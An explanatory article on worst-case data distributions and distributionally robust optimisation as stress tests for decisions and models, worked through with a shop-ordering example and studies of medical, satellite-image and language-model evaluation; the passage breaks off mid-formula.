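# Worst-case data distributions as stress tests for machine-learning decisions

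## What it means to test a decision against a worst-case distribution

A worst-case distribution is a pattern of data under which a decision gives its worst average result, among all patterns close to the existing data. The decision can be a medical prediction model, an investment portfolio, an image classifier or the quantity of goods a shop orders for tomorrow. People usually judge a decision by its average result on past data, which is a fair guide as long as the future resembles the past. A stress test with a worst-case distribution relaxes that assumption by letting the data drift from the past, up to a limit the tester sets. An optimisation procedure then searches within that limit for the most harmful pattern.

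The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which chooses the decision that performs best under its own worst-case distribution. DRO developed in operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions such as stocking, scheduling and investing. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), Herbert Scarf is commonly credited with pioneering it in a 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value in a given set of possible values. Researchers neglected that idea until the late 1990s. Because it treats every value in the set alike, its decisions can be too cautious. DRO instead takes the worst case over whole distributions. Work on financial stress tests led to a similar idea.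 In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) proposed searching systematically for the worst portfolio loss within a region of plausible scenarios.

### Loss and the nominal distribution

A modern version of Scarf's problem introduces the basic terms. Suppose a shop orders 100 units of a product each morning, before it knows the day's demand. Each unsold unit costs the shop 1, and each unit of demand it can't meet costs it 3. On five past days, demand was 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 units.

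The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a decision turned out on one data point. Here a data point is one day's demand, $z$, and the decision is the order, $\theta$, so

$$\ell(\theta, z) = 1\cdot\max(\theta - z,\, 0) + 3\cdot\max(z - \theta,\, 0).$$

On the day with demand 80, the shop had 20 units left over and the loss was 20. On the day with demand 120, it was 20 units short and the loss was 60. The five losses are 20, 10, 0, 30 and 60, and their mean is 24.

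The test starts from the *nominal distribution*, $P$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes two common choices for it: the recorded data, each with equal probability, or a smooth curve, such as the normal distribution, whose mean and spread come from the data. The shop uses its recorded data, so each of the five demands has probability one fifth, and the average loss under $P$ is 24.

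Even if the customers never change, that average over past data is too optimistic for a decision tuned to the same data, though it is an unbiased estimate for one fixed beforehand, as Kuhn and colleagues show in the same 2019 tutorial. The best order for these five days is 110, with a mean loss of 18. (*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) gives the general rule for this problem, which is to order enough to cover demand on a certain share of days. With costs of 3 and 1, the share is three quarters.) The best order might well be different for another five days with the same customers, so a shop that picks 110 because of these data should expect to lose somewhat more than 18. Operations researchers call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. It resembles the overfitting that makes a machine-learning model look better on its training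 data than on new data.

### Distribution shift, the ambiguity set and the radius

More records would eliminate the optimizer's curse but would not help against *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two common forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a hospital begins to see older patients. In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, as when a disease becomes more common. Cheng and colleagues add some everyday causes, such as a new region, season or market.

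A shift in the data can increase or reduce the loss. If demand rises by 10 units on each of the five days, the order of 100 loses 38 on average. If demand falls by 10 units, it loses only 18, less than on the original data, because unsold units cost less than missing ones. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the shift and on the decision being tested, as well as on the size of the shift.

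DRO handles this by considering many changes at once. The *ambiguity set* is the set of distributions close enough to the nominal one to be worth considering, and the *radius*, $\varepsilon$, is the number that fixes how far from the nominal distribution they may lie. "Far" requires a measure of distance between distributions. One common choice is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Raising every day's demand by 10 units moves all the probability by 10, so the raised demand lies at a Wasserstein distance of 10 from the original. With $B_\varepsilon(P)$ for the ambiguity set, the worst-case problem for the order is

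$$\max_{Q \,\in\, B_\varepsilon(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta, Z)\big].$$

The order $\theta$ stays fixed while $Q$ ranges over every distribution in the set. $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average loss when demand $Z$ follows $Q$, and a distribution that gives the maximum average loss is called a *worst-case distribution*, or least favourable distribution. At radius zero the set contains only $P$, so the maximum is 24 again. A larger radius admits more distributions, so the maximum cannot fall.

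The result therefore depends on the radius, which can be set in two different ways. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) use a statistical rule. The radius shrinks as data accumulate and is chosen so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent confidence. The highest average loss in the set is then an upper bound, at that confidence, on the decision's true average loss. The rule assumes that past and future data come from the same source, so it protects against having seen too few days but not against a change in the customers. Protecting against such a change requires somebody to judge how large it could realistically be. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), who apply the same maximum to financial portfolios in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, say that their radius "has to be chosen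 by hand" and expresses how unsure the modeller is.

### Testing a decision and training a robust one

The formula above evaluates one order. DRO proper wraps a second optimisation around it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \,\in\, B_\varepsilon(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta, Z)\big].$$

The inner maximum tests a decision, and the outer minimum turns that test into a training method by selecting the decision with the best result. A toy ambiguity set can show the difference between the two. Its three members are the five past demands, the same demands raised by 10 units, and the same demands lowered by 10. Real ambiguity sets usually contain infinitely many distributions, most of them more complicated than these.

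| Order | Average loss, past demand | Demand up by 10 | Demand down by 10 | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 38 | 18 | 38 |
| 110 | 18 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 120 | 20 | 18 | 30 | 30 |

To test the order of 100, the shop reads across the first row to 38. To train a robust order, it computes the last column for every order it could place and picks the order with the smallest entry. Among these three orders, that is 110. If the shop may order any whole number of units, the robust order is 112, slightly above the best order for the past data, because running short costs more than overstocking.

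In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues describe the full problem as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and a fictitious adversary then picks the distribution. A test is the adversary's half of that game, which the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues calls "nature's subproblem". A hospital may want to know where a diagnosis model it has bought would fail, or a bank where its portfolio would, without planning to rebuild either. Breuer and Csiszár likewise take the portfolio as given, and contrast their work with economics research that looks for the best choice under the same kind of uncertainty. A robust decision succeeds if it loses less when conditions change, whereas a test succeeds if it exposes a weakness that could really occur, even if nobody then changes the decision.

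### The worst-case value and the worst-case distribution

A test has two outputs, the *worst-case value* and the worst-case distribution, and it is easy to report only one. For the order of 100 in the toy set, the value is 38, and the distribution describes a scenario, a run of days on which customers want 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 units.

The worst-case average loss is useful for comparing decisions and for checking a decision against a limit. Here it is 38, so a shop that can bear an average loss of 40 passes the test. If demand follows one of the distributions in the set, the average loss cannot exceed 38. This guarantee doesn't hold for distributions outside the set.

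The worst-case value measures severity, but a manager has to see the scenario behind it to judge whether it is plausible or to find a remedy. She can look at the five demands and ask what could produce them (a rival's closure, perhaps) and whether a larger order on certain days would help. From the value alone she could not tell whether it came from a plausible rise in demand or from a pattern that no shop has ever met. Cheng and colleagues make this point about stress tests in operations research, where they want adverse scenarios that people can sample and inspect as well as a worst-case value. Similarly, the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for banking supervisors, requires stress scenarios to be plausible and severe and to suggest ways of reducing risk, according to Breuer and colleagues.

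A worst-case distribution is also specific to one decision. The rise in demand is the worst of the three distributions for an order of 100 but the mildest for an order of 120, which does worst when demand falls. Someone who runs a second model on the first model's worst-case distribution learns something about the second model but has not found its worst case.

Some problems have a worst-case value but no distribution that attains it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to construct a worst-case distribution when one exists. When none exists, they construct a sequence of distributions whose average losses approach the worst-case value but never reach it. (This is why mathematicians write "sup", for supremum, where the formulas above have "max".) In that case the value is still exact, but a tester who wants a specific scenario has to use one that is nearly the worst.

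### Written scenarios and adversarial examples

Most stress tests outside mathematics start with a scenario written by experts. For its 2026 test of 32 large banks, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) described a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. The Board said its scenarios are not forecasts. In its June results, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) estimated that the banks would lose nearly $708 billion in this recession. Their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, well above the required 4.5 per cent.

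That result is reassuring, but it covers only one recession. Another, no less plausible, might hurt a particular bank more, and the exercise doesn't search for it. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) argue in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* that handpicked scenarios can mislead by omitting dangerous cases or by being too implausible to matter. They propose searching an ambiguity set for the worst distribution instead. The written scenario still has the advantage that all 32 banks face the same recession and anyone can follow the economic story, whereas a computed worst case differs from bank to bank and need not make economic sense.

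Searching for a worst-case distribution also doesn't settle what counts as plausible. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, shares the worry about handpicked scenarios but objects that the tester also imposes the neighbourhood around a baseline model from outside. He proposes deriving plausibility from the model itself, by finding which combinations of causes are most likely given a large loss. This relies on assumptions about how the causes behave at extremes that the data barely cover, but his objection still holds, because a distribution can lie within the neighbourhood without being plausible.

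An *adversarial example* is a different kind of worst case, in which someone slightly alters an existing data point so that a model gets it wrong. In the shop, if demand on the day with demand 110 could change by up to 5 units, the worst value would be 115, which would raise the loss from 30 to 45. This shows how the decision performs at one point, but not how common such points might become or what would happen to the average loss.

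*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), a study of neural networks that trade to offset financial risks, distinguishes two kinds of attack. A pointwise attack looks for the worst input within a small ball around one original input, while a distributional attack looks for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that pointwise attacks put the same limit on every input, whereas distributional ones may alter some inputs more than others. Because the limit is shared across the data, a distributional adversary can leave most inputs alone and concentrate its changes on the few where they do the most damage. Bai and Jiang's attack algorithms include two standard pointwise methods as special cases.

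### Reweighting points and moving them

A tester can turn the nominal distribution into a worse one in two basic ways. *Reweighting* changes how often the existing data points occur without changing the points themselves. The shop's busy days might become more frequent and its quiet days rarer, or a medical data set might give more weight to a group of patients for whom a model performs poorly. *Moving* changes the points, for example by making a busy day busier or an image darker. The tester can move the recorded points one by one or train a neural network to generate any number of altered points.

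The choice of distance determines whether probability can move to new outcomes or only be reweighted among existing ones. A Wasserstein distance allows movement because it measures how far probability travels. Relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and it is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal one. An ambiguity set that uses it can therefore only reweight. In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because reweighting past data ignores "black swans", disastrous events unlike anything on record. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also point out that if the true distribution is continuous, no reweighting of a finite data set can equal it, so a relative-entropy set around the data never contains the true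 distribution, whatever its radius.

How much this matters depends on the nominal distribution. Reweighting the shop's five recorded days cannot produce a demand of 130. But if the shop starts from a smooth curve fitted to those days, 130 already has a small probability, which reweighting can raise. Breuer and Csiszár, who work with fitted models of this kind, mention the objection to their own ambiguity sets but do not think it is a serious obstacle in practice.

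An advantage of reweighting recorded data is that every point in the resulting scenario was observed, so only the frequencies can be disputed. Moving the points can instead produce impossible cases, such as a patient whose test results cannot occur together or an image that no camera would take. The tester can rule out some of these in advance, for instance by forbidding negative prices, but only where someone can specify what is impossible.

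## A prediction model tested on its worst-served subpopulation

Medical researchers often check a prediction model by comparing its average loss across groups of patients, such as men and women or different age bands. Each group's average is a reweighting of the data that puts all the weight on that group. This check finds a weakness only if somebody thought of the right group beforehand. A model that does well enough for older patients and for women may still do badly for older women with a particular gene, and there are too many such combinations to list.

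*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) proposes a test that searches for the worst-served group. The tester chooses some features, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum group size, $\alpha$, as a share of the data. The test then estimates a finished model's worst average loss over all subpopulations of at least that size that these features can describe. Li and colleagues chose to evaluate models rather than train robust ones partly because existing robust training methods don't scale to large neural networks.

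### The worst share of the losses

For the shop, a subpopulation is a selection of days. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it must contain at least two of the five recorded days. For the order of 100, the worst subpopulation is the two days with demand 110 and 120, which cost 30 and 60, or 45 on average. Adding more days lowers the average because the other days are cheaper. The average cost is 36.7 for the worst 60 per cent of days, 30 for the worst 80 per cent, and 24 for all five.

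The share $\alpha$ does the work of the radius, except that a smaller share admits more distributions. Formally, a distribution $Q$ belongs to the ambiguity set if the nominal distribution $P$ is a mixture that contains enough of it:

$$P = a\,Q + (1-a)\,Q' \quad \text{for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some other distribution } Q'.$$

$Q$ can therefore raise the probability of any data point by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a day's probability can rise from 20 per cent to at most 50 per cent, so the worst-case distribution has to include a second day.

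Financial analysts know the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses as *conditional value-at-risk*, and they have a convenient formula for it. With $\mu$ for the loss,

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\mu - \eta,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a candidate cutoff between the worst-served cases and the rest. In the shop example, only the loss of 60 exceeds a cutoff of 30. The excess is 30, which averages to 6 over the five days. Dividing by 0.4 gives 15, and adding the cutoff gives 45. Cutoffs of 0 and 40 give larger values, 60 and 50. With the formula, we can search over one number instead of infinitely many subpopulations.

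### Why the features matter

A patient's loss depends partly on luck, so a test that grouped patients by their own losses would mostly collect the unlucky ones. Suppose a dose model's errors were purely random and normally distributed. The 5 per cent of patients with the largest squared errors would have about 5.6 times the average loss, even though the model was equally accurate for every kind of patient.

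Li and colleagues therefore don't use the individual loss. They use the average loss among patients who share the same features $Z$,

$$\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss} \mid Z = z\big],$$

and look for the subpopulation in which this average is highest. Bad luck that has nothing to do with the features then cancels out. If the shop's days with demand 80 and 120 were both Saturdays, and $Z$ recorded only whether a day was a Saturday, then $\mu$ would be 40 for Saturdays and 13.3 for other days. The worst 40 per cent of days would be the Saturdays, at a cost of 40 instead of 45.

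The result thus depends on both the features and the share. A test on a single feature is mild and may miss groups defined by combinations of features. If $Z$ includes all inputs and the outcome, the test uses individual losses again and is at its most pessimistic. To choose the share, Li and colleagues suggest starting from a group that people already care about. In the medical data described below, the rarest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5 per cent, so a test at $\alpha = 0.05$ covers that group and every other group of that size, whether or not anyone has named it.

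### Estimating the worst case

A data set contains each patient's loss but not $\mu(z)$, and it may include only one patient with a given combination of age, genes and medical history. Li and colleagues therefore estimate $\mu(z)$ with a second model, in five steps.

1. Split the test data into several parts and set one aside. None of it may have served to train the model under test.
2. On the remaining parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the features $Z$. Any regression method will do. Li and colleagues use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.
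3. Find the cutoff that separates the highest share $\alpha$ of the predicted losses from the rest, and mark everyone above it as worst served.
4. On the part set aside, average the worst share $\alpha$ of the predicted losses. Then add a correction, the average gap between the actual and the predicted losses of the people marked in step 3.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

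If the second model predicts an average loss of 4 for the marked patients and their actual average is 4.6, the correction adds 0.6. Apart from small differences in where the cutoff falls, the estimate is then the actual average loss, on fresh data, of the patients the second model marked. Those patients are only one subpopulation of the permitted size, so their true average loss cannot exceed the worst case. A second model that marks the wrong patients will therefore tend to make the test too lenient.

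Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of data points, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. They also tested a classifier at $\alpha = 0.3$ in a simulation where the rule linking inputs to labels flips for 5 per cent of the points. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 points, the estimates converged on the true worst-case loss of 0.647.

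### The certificate

Some testers can't name a share but do know what loss they could accept. For them, Li and colleagues turn the question round and look for the smallest share at which the worst-case loss stays within a limit $\bar\ell$:

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\,\}.$$

They call $\alpha^*$ a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better, although the name doesn't make this obvious. With a cost limit of 30, the shop's order of 100 has a certificate of 0.8. Any selection of at least 80 per cent of the recorded days costs 30 or less on average, but the worst three days average 36.7, which is over the limit. An order of 110 costs at most 30 on each of the five days, so it stays within the limit for any share of the days and its certificate is 0.

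Because the worst-case loss falls as the share grows, a computer can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving an interval. For the statistical guarantee, the tester chooses a floor, the smallest share of interest. With high probability, either the estimate is close to the true certificate or the true certificate is below that floor. The guarantee weakens as the floor approaches zero, and Li and colleagues suspect that no method could avoid this.

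### Warfarin doses

Li and colleagues' first real data set covers 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a common blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. Clinicians had found each patient's dose by trial and error. An earlier study by an international consortium had found that plain linear regression predicted the dose at least as well, on average, as neural networks and other complicated models. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the simple model achieved this at the expense of some patients.

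They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear method that keeps its coefficients small), boosted trees and random forests. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and $Z$ contained every available feature. Linear regression closely matched the other three models at every subpopulation share tested, down to 5 per cent. This is useful for a hospital that would prefer a model its doctors can understand.

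But all four models did much worse on small subpopulations. For a subpopulation of 5 per cent, the loss was up to six times the average. The features in $Z$ did not include the dose, so luck alone should not produce a gap that large if the second model works as intended. To act on the gap, a hospital would need to know who these patients are. The second model can also help identify them because it predicts a loss for every combination of features. Li and colleagues suggest using it to decide where to collect more data.

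### Satellite images

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether the method predicts anything. It uses satellite images classified into 62 categories of land and building use. Li and colleagues took models trained on 76,863 images from before 2014, ran the subpopulation test on other images from the same years, and then evaluated the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of these use the DenseNet design, one with ordinary training and the other with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to make it robust. The third, DPN-68, has a different design. The fourth model is a version of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. All four classified about 60 per cent of the older images correctly, but CLIP had a clearly lower worst-case loss on those images,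 and its lead grew as the worst-served subpopulation's share shrank. Results on the later images confirmed this advantage.

| Model | Accuracy, older images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Loss, older images | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
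| DenseNet, IRM | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

Choosing by average loss on the older images would have selected the DenseNet with IRM, which had the lowest accuracy on the later ones. In two further comparisons, the model with the lower worst-case loss was more accurate on the later images. ResNet-18, another ImageNet network, and a CLIP version adjusted to match it both had an average loss of 2.84 on the older images. ResNet-18 had a loss of 5.05 on the worst 10 per cent and a later accuracy of 0.40, compared with 3.47 and 0.45 for the CLIP version. VGG-11 had a worst-case loss of 6.07 and a later accuracy of 0.45, compared with 3.54 and 0.48 for its CLIP counterpart.

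The experiment is less decisive than the table suggests. In the main comparison, CLIP's average loss on the older images was originally 1.6, well below the DenseNets' 2.4 to 2.8. Li and colleagues raised it to match the worst competitor by changing a temperature setting that controls how confident the predictions are. They wanted to see whether the test would identify the robust model when average loss didn't favor it, and it did. But someone choosing among the original models would have picked CLIP on average loss anyway.

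The temperature adjustment may also have helped CLIP in the test. Making a model less confident can raise its average loss while lowering the loss on its confident mistakes, which dominate small shares. According to the appendix, the ordinary DenseNet did badly partly because it was overconfident when wrong. The adjustment can't explain CLIP's later accuracy lead of 3 to 5 percentage points, because it doesn't change the top-ranked category. So the method did identify the better model, though the size of the gap in loss is hard to interpret. A version of CLIP won every comparison, so this is evidence about one family of models, which Li and colleagues included because others had already found it robust.

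However, Li and colleagues also report in the appendix that the second model's predictions understated the most extreme losses, and more so for the ImageNet networks than for CLIP. They conclude that the true gap between the models is probably wider than they estimated.

Reweighting can also represent part of the real shift in these data. The later years had many more African images of houses and apartment blocks, which changed the mix of regions and categories. In the test on the older images, the worst-case loss rose much more sharply when Li and colleagues added the true category to the features than when they used only region and year.

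### A limit on relative entropy

The subpopulation test puts a cap on how much weight any one data point can gain. The other common reweighting puts a limit on the relative entropy of the whole distribution. If the nominal distribution gives data point $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the new one gives it $q_i$, the relative entropy is

$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions part. To find the worst case, one can maximise the average loss minus $\lambda$ times the relative entropy, where $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the past data. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one point to another must bring no gain. This requires $\ell_i - \lambda \log(q_i/p_i)$ to be the same for every point, and therefore

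$$q_i \;\propto\; p_i\, e^{\ell_i/\lambda}.$$

Each point's weight grows exponentially with its loss. A lower penalty $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger radius and a harsher scenario. The reweightings for the shop's order of 100 are below.

| | Loss | Past data | Worst 40% of days | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 80 | 20 | 20% | 0% | 17% | 9% |
| Demand 90 | 10 | 20% | 0% | 14% | 6% |
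| Demand 100 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| Demand 110 | 30 | 20% | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Demand 120 | 60 | 20% | 50% | 37% | 67% |
| Average loss | | 24 | 45 | 33.4 | 47.1 |
| Relative entropy | | 0 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

With $\lambda = 20$, the day with demand 120 gets 67 per cent of the weight, more than the 50 per cent it could have in the worst 40 per cent of days. The average loss is also higher, 47.1 against 45, but the relative entropy is lower because the exponential weights leave a little weight on every day. Using only the worst 40 per cent of days gives three of the five no weight, which greatly increases the relative entropy.

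In practice the tester usually fixes the radius $\varepsilon$ and solves for $\lambda$. Breuer and Csiszár give the equation, which in terms of losses is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}{\lambda} - \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] = \varepsilon.$$

For $\lambda = 20$, the left-hand side is $2.36 - 1.79$, or about 0.57, as in the table. The equation has no solution once the radius reaches the negative logarithm of the worst outcome's nominal probability, which is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ for the shop. At that radius and above, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the worst outcome, so the test shows only that the worst day on record was bad.

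Breuer and Csiszár propose these distributions for financial stress tests and call them mixed scenarios, in contrast to the single set of interest rates, share prices and so on that Breuer and colleagues looked for in 2009. A bank that already simulates thousands of market movements can compute its portfolio's loss for each and reweight the simulations with the exponential formula, so it does not need to devise a recession scenario.

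The formula breaks down, however, for financial models that give extreme losses so much probability that the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the worst-case average loss is then infinite at any positive radius. A fitted model can cause this problem, but recorded data can't, because their largest loss is finite.

They also object to conditional value-at-risk as a measure of model error, because its ambiguity set contains distributions so different from the nominal one that they could hardly have produced the same historical data. This objection is fair if the purpose is to account for a badly estimated model, since no sensible re-estimate of the shop's demand would assign zero probability to three of the five recorded days. But Li and colleagues have a different purpose. A dose model developed on a whole country may be used in a clinic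 that treats mainly one kind of patient, where the other patients really are absent.

The two approaches are mathematically closer than this dispute suggests. Li and colleagues show, building on known results, that a very broad class of worst cases over reweightings can be written as mixtures of worst-share averages at different values of $\alpha$. The shop's distribution for $\lambda = 20$, for example, is 52 per cent the single worst day, 17 per cent the unchanged record and, for the remainder, the worst two, three and four days. A relative-entropy test therefore covers several subpopulation sizes at once, while Li and colleagues' basic test requires the tester to choose one.

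### Unseen cases and small groups

Reweighting adds no new cases, so a hospital that has never treated patients with a certain condition can't use it to learn how its model would perform on them, even if the worst-case loss is low. This can be easy to overlook when features define the subpopulation, because "patients over 80" sounds general even though the test includes only the patients over 80 in the data.

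Even if the cases exist, there may be few of them. In the warfarin data, a 5 per cent share is about 240 patients, and Li and colleagues' error bounds grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Exponential weights cause the same problem less visibly, because every point stays in the data. Statisticians measure the loss of information with an effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. With $\lambda = 20$, the shop's five days carry about as much information as two equally weighted days.

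Searching for the worst group can also mislead, because a small group can look bad by chance and the search will tend to find it. Li and colleagues guard against this by choosing the group on one part of the data and measuring its loss on another. The shop's figure of 45 lacks this protection because the same five days were used for both steps.

Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that small groups are a problem for ordinary subgroup tests too. Test results are noisiest for minorities, for whom models also tend to be least reliable. They train a generative model on the real test data and use it to produce synthetic cases for the small group, and they report more accurate estimates than from the real data alone. However, the generative model adds no new information about the group. It fills the gaps with patterns from the rest of the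 data, so its estimates are good only to the extent that the group follows those patterns. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generative models and measure uncertainty by how much the models disagree.

### Groups that are hard for any model

If the test finds a subpopulation with a high loss, the model may not be at fault, even when there is plenty of data on that group, because the group's outcomes may be hard to predict.

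Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, provide evidence on this from hospital records. They studied training methods rather than tests. Their five prediction tasks covered deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions, with data on 212,140 patients from Stanford and two intensive-care databases of 21,139 and 30,680 patients. For groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, they compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives:

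- a separate model for each group
- training batches with equal numbers from each group
- choosing the model version with the best result for its worst group
- several forms of DRO, which train directly for the worst group

None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training overall, for the worst group, or for each group separately. There were a few gains; for example, balanced batches made predicted risks of death more accurate for Black patients at Stanford. But even training that concentrated on the worst-served group rarely improved that group's results.

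Part of the reason is the loss itself. Among the Stanford patients, 0.6 per cent of those aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1 per cent of those aged 75 to 89. Suppose a forecaster knew only these two rates and gave every patient the rate for their age group. The average cross-entropy, the usual loss for such predictions, would be about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older. The older patients would look more than four times worse served, although the forecaster knows equally little about both groups. Pfohl and colleagues found that the real model's loss also rose with the death rate in nearly every comparison.

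The group that appears worst served can depend on the performance measure. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. It was 0.73 both for the oldest patients and for those aged 18 to 29, very few of whom died, but 0.89 for the age group just above 18 to 29. A worst-subpopulation test based on the loss would tend not to select the patients aged 18 to 29.

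Comparing models on the same group is a rough way to tell whether the group is hard to predict or the model is bad. If another model does much better there, the first one had room to improve. This was true of the African satellite images, where CLIP classified 38 per cent correctly and the other models 31 to 33 per cent. For the warfarin patients, four quite different models all deteriorated in a similar way, which suggests that the available features don't contain enough information to predict those patients' doses, although all four models could share a flaw. If the features are the problem, changing the model will not help much. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the affected patients, or measurements that make the outcome easier to predict.

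Their study is limited because it mostly used large data sets and flexible models, and it divided patients by one attribute at a time. It could have missed problems that better training would solve in the combinations of attributes that Li and colleagues' test is designed to find.

### Language-model test sets

Reweighting needs only one loss per test item, so a tester can apply it to a language model without access to its inner workings. *SHARP* (2026) does this for social harms. It gives each model a risk score on every prompt in a test set and uses conditional value-at-risk as its main safety comparison. The figure is the average score on the worst 5 per cent of prompts, which is the worst-case average over all subpopulations of at least that share. (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure to train models instead of testing them.)

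*SHARP*, however, ranks each prompt by its own score, without averaging over similar prompts. The worst 5 per cent may therefore include both prompts that expose a real weakness and prompts that happened to get unlucky answers, and the set will differ between models. Li and colleagues suggest features for language tasks, such as a prompt's length or a description of its content. With these, the test could identify a kind of prompt that a model handles badly, which is more useful to a developer than a list of failures.

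A test set of a thousand prompts also can't contain the worst of the many thousands that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability of an unwanted behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 later queries. In trials on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, the better of two methods came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The test queries and the later ones came from the same pool, so the forecasts assume that users will send the same mix of prompts.

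## A diagnosis model tested under shifts in medical practice

The worst-served subpopulation of a hospital's patients can differ from the others in age, illness and treatment all at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that searching this freely may be overly conservative when the features have a natural structure that the search ignores. Testers also often have a narrower question, such as how a diagnosis model will perform when it moves to a second hospital where the patients are much the same but the doctors order more blood tests. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who look ill, so the order is a clue to the diagnosis, whatever the result. A tester would not learn much about the effect of a change in test orders from a worst case made up of unusually old patients.

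Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester choose which part of the data may change. Their intended user is an outside reviewer, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who has a finished model and a single test set. The FDA helped fund the work. The three researchers later worked with FDA staff on a method for finding patient subgroups on which a model may underperform, described in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024).

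### Holding the patients fixed

The tester sorts the variables into three groups. The fixed variables $F$, such as age, sex and whether the patient has the disease, keep their distribution. The shifting variables $S$, such as whether a doctor ordered a test, may become more or less common among patients with the same $F$. The remaining variables $R$, such as the test result, depend on the other two in the same way as before. In symbols,

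$$P(F, S, R) = P(F)\; P(S \mid F)\; P(R \mid S, F),$$

and only the middle factor changes.

Within these limits, the test again looks for the worst subpopulation of a given share $\alpha$ (Subbaswamy and colleagues write this share as $1-\alpha$), but the subpopulation must now include the same share of every type of patient. At $\alpha = 0.4$, it includes 40 per cent of the 30-year-old women without the disease, 40 per cent of the 70-year-old men with it, and so on. Within each type, the test can choose patients only by their test orders. In a trial at a share of 0.6, a search over all the features substantially changed the age distribution, while a search over test orders left it unchanged.

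The formula for the worst-case loss is close to the earlier one for conditional value-at-risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(F) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(\mu(S,F) - \eta(F),\, 0\big)\Big].$$

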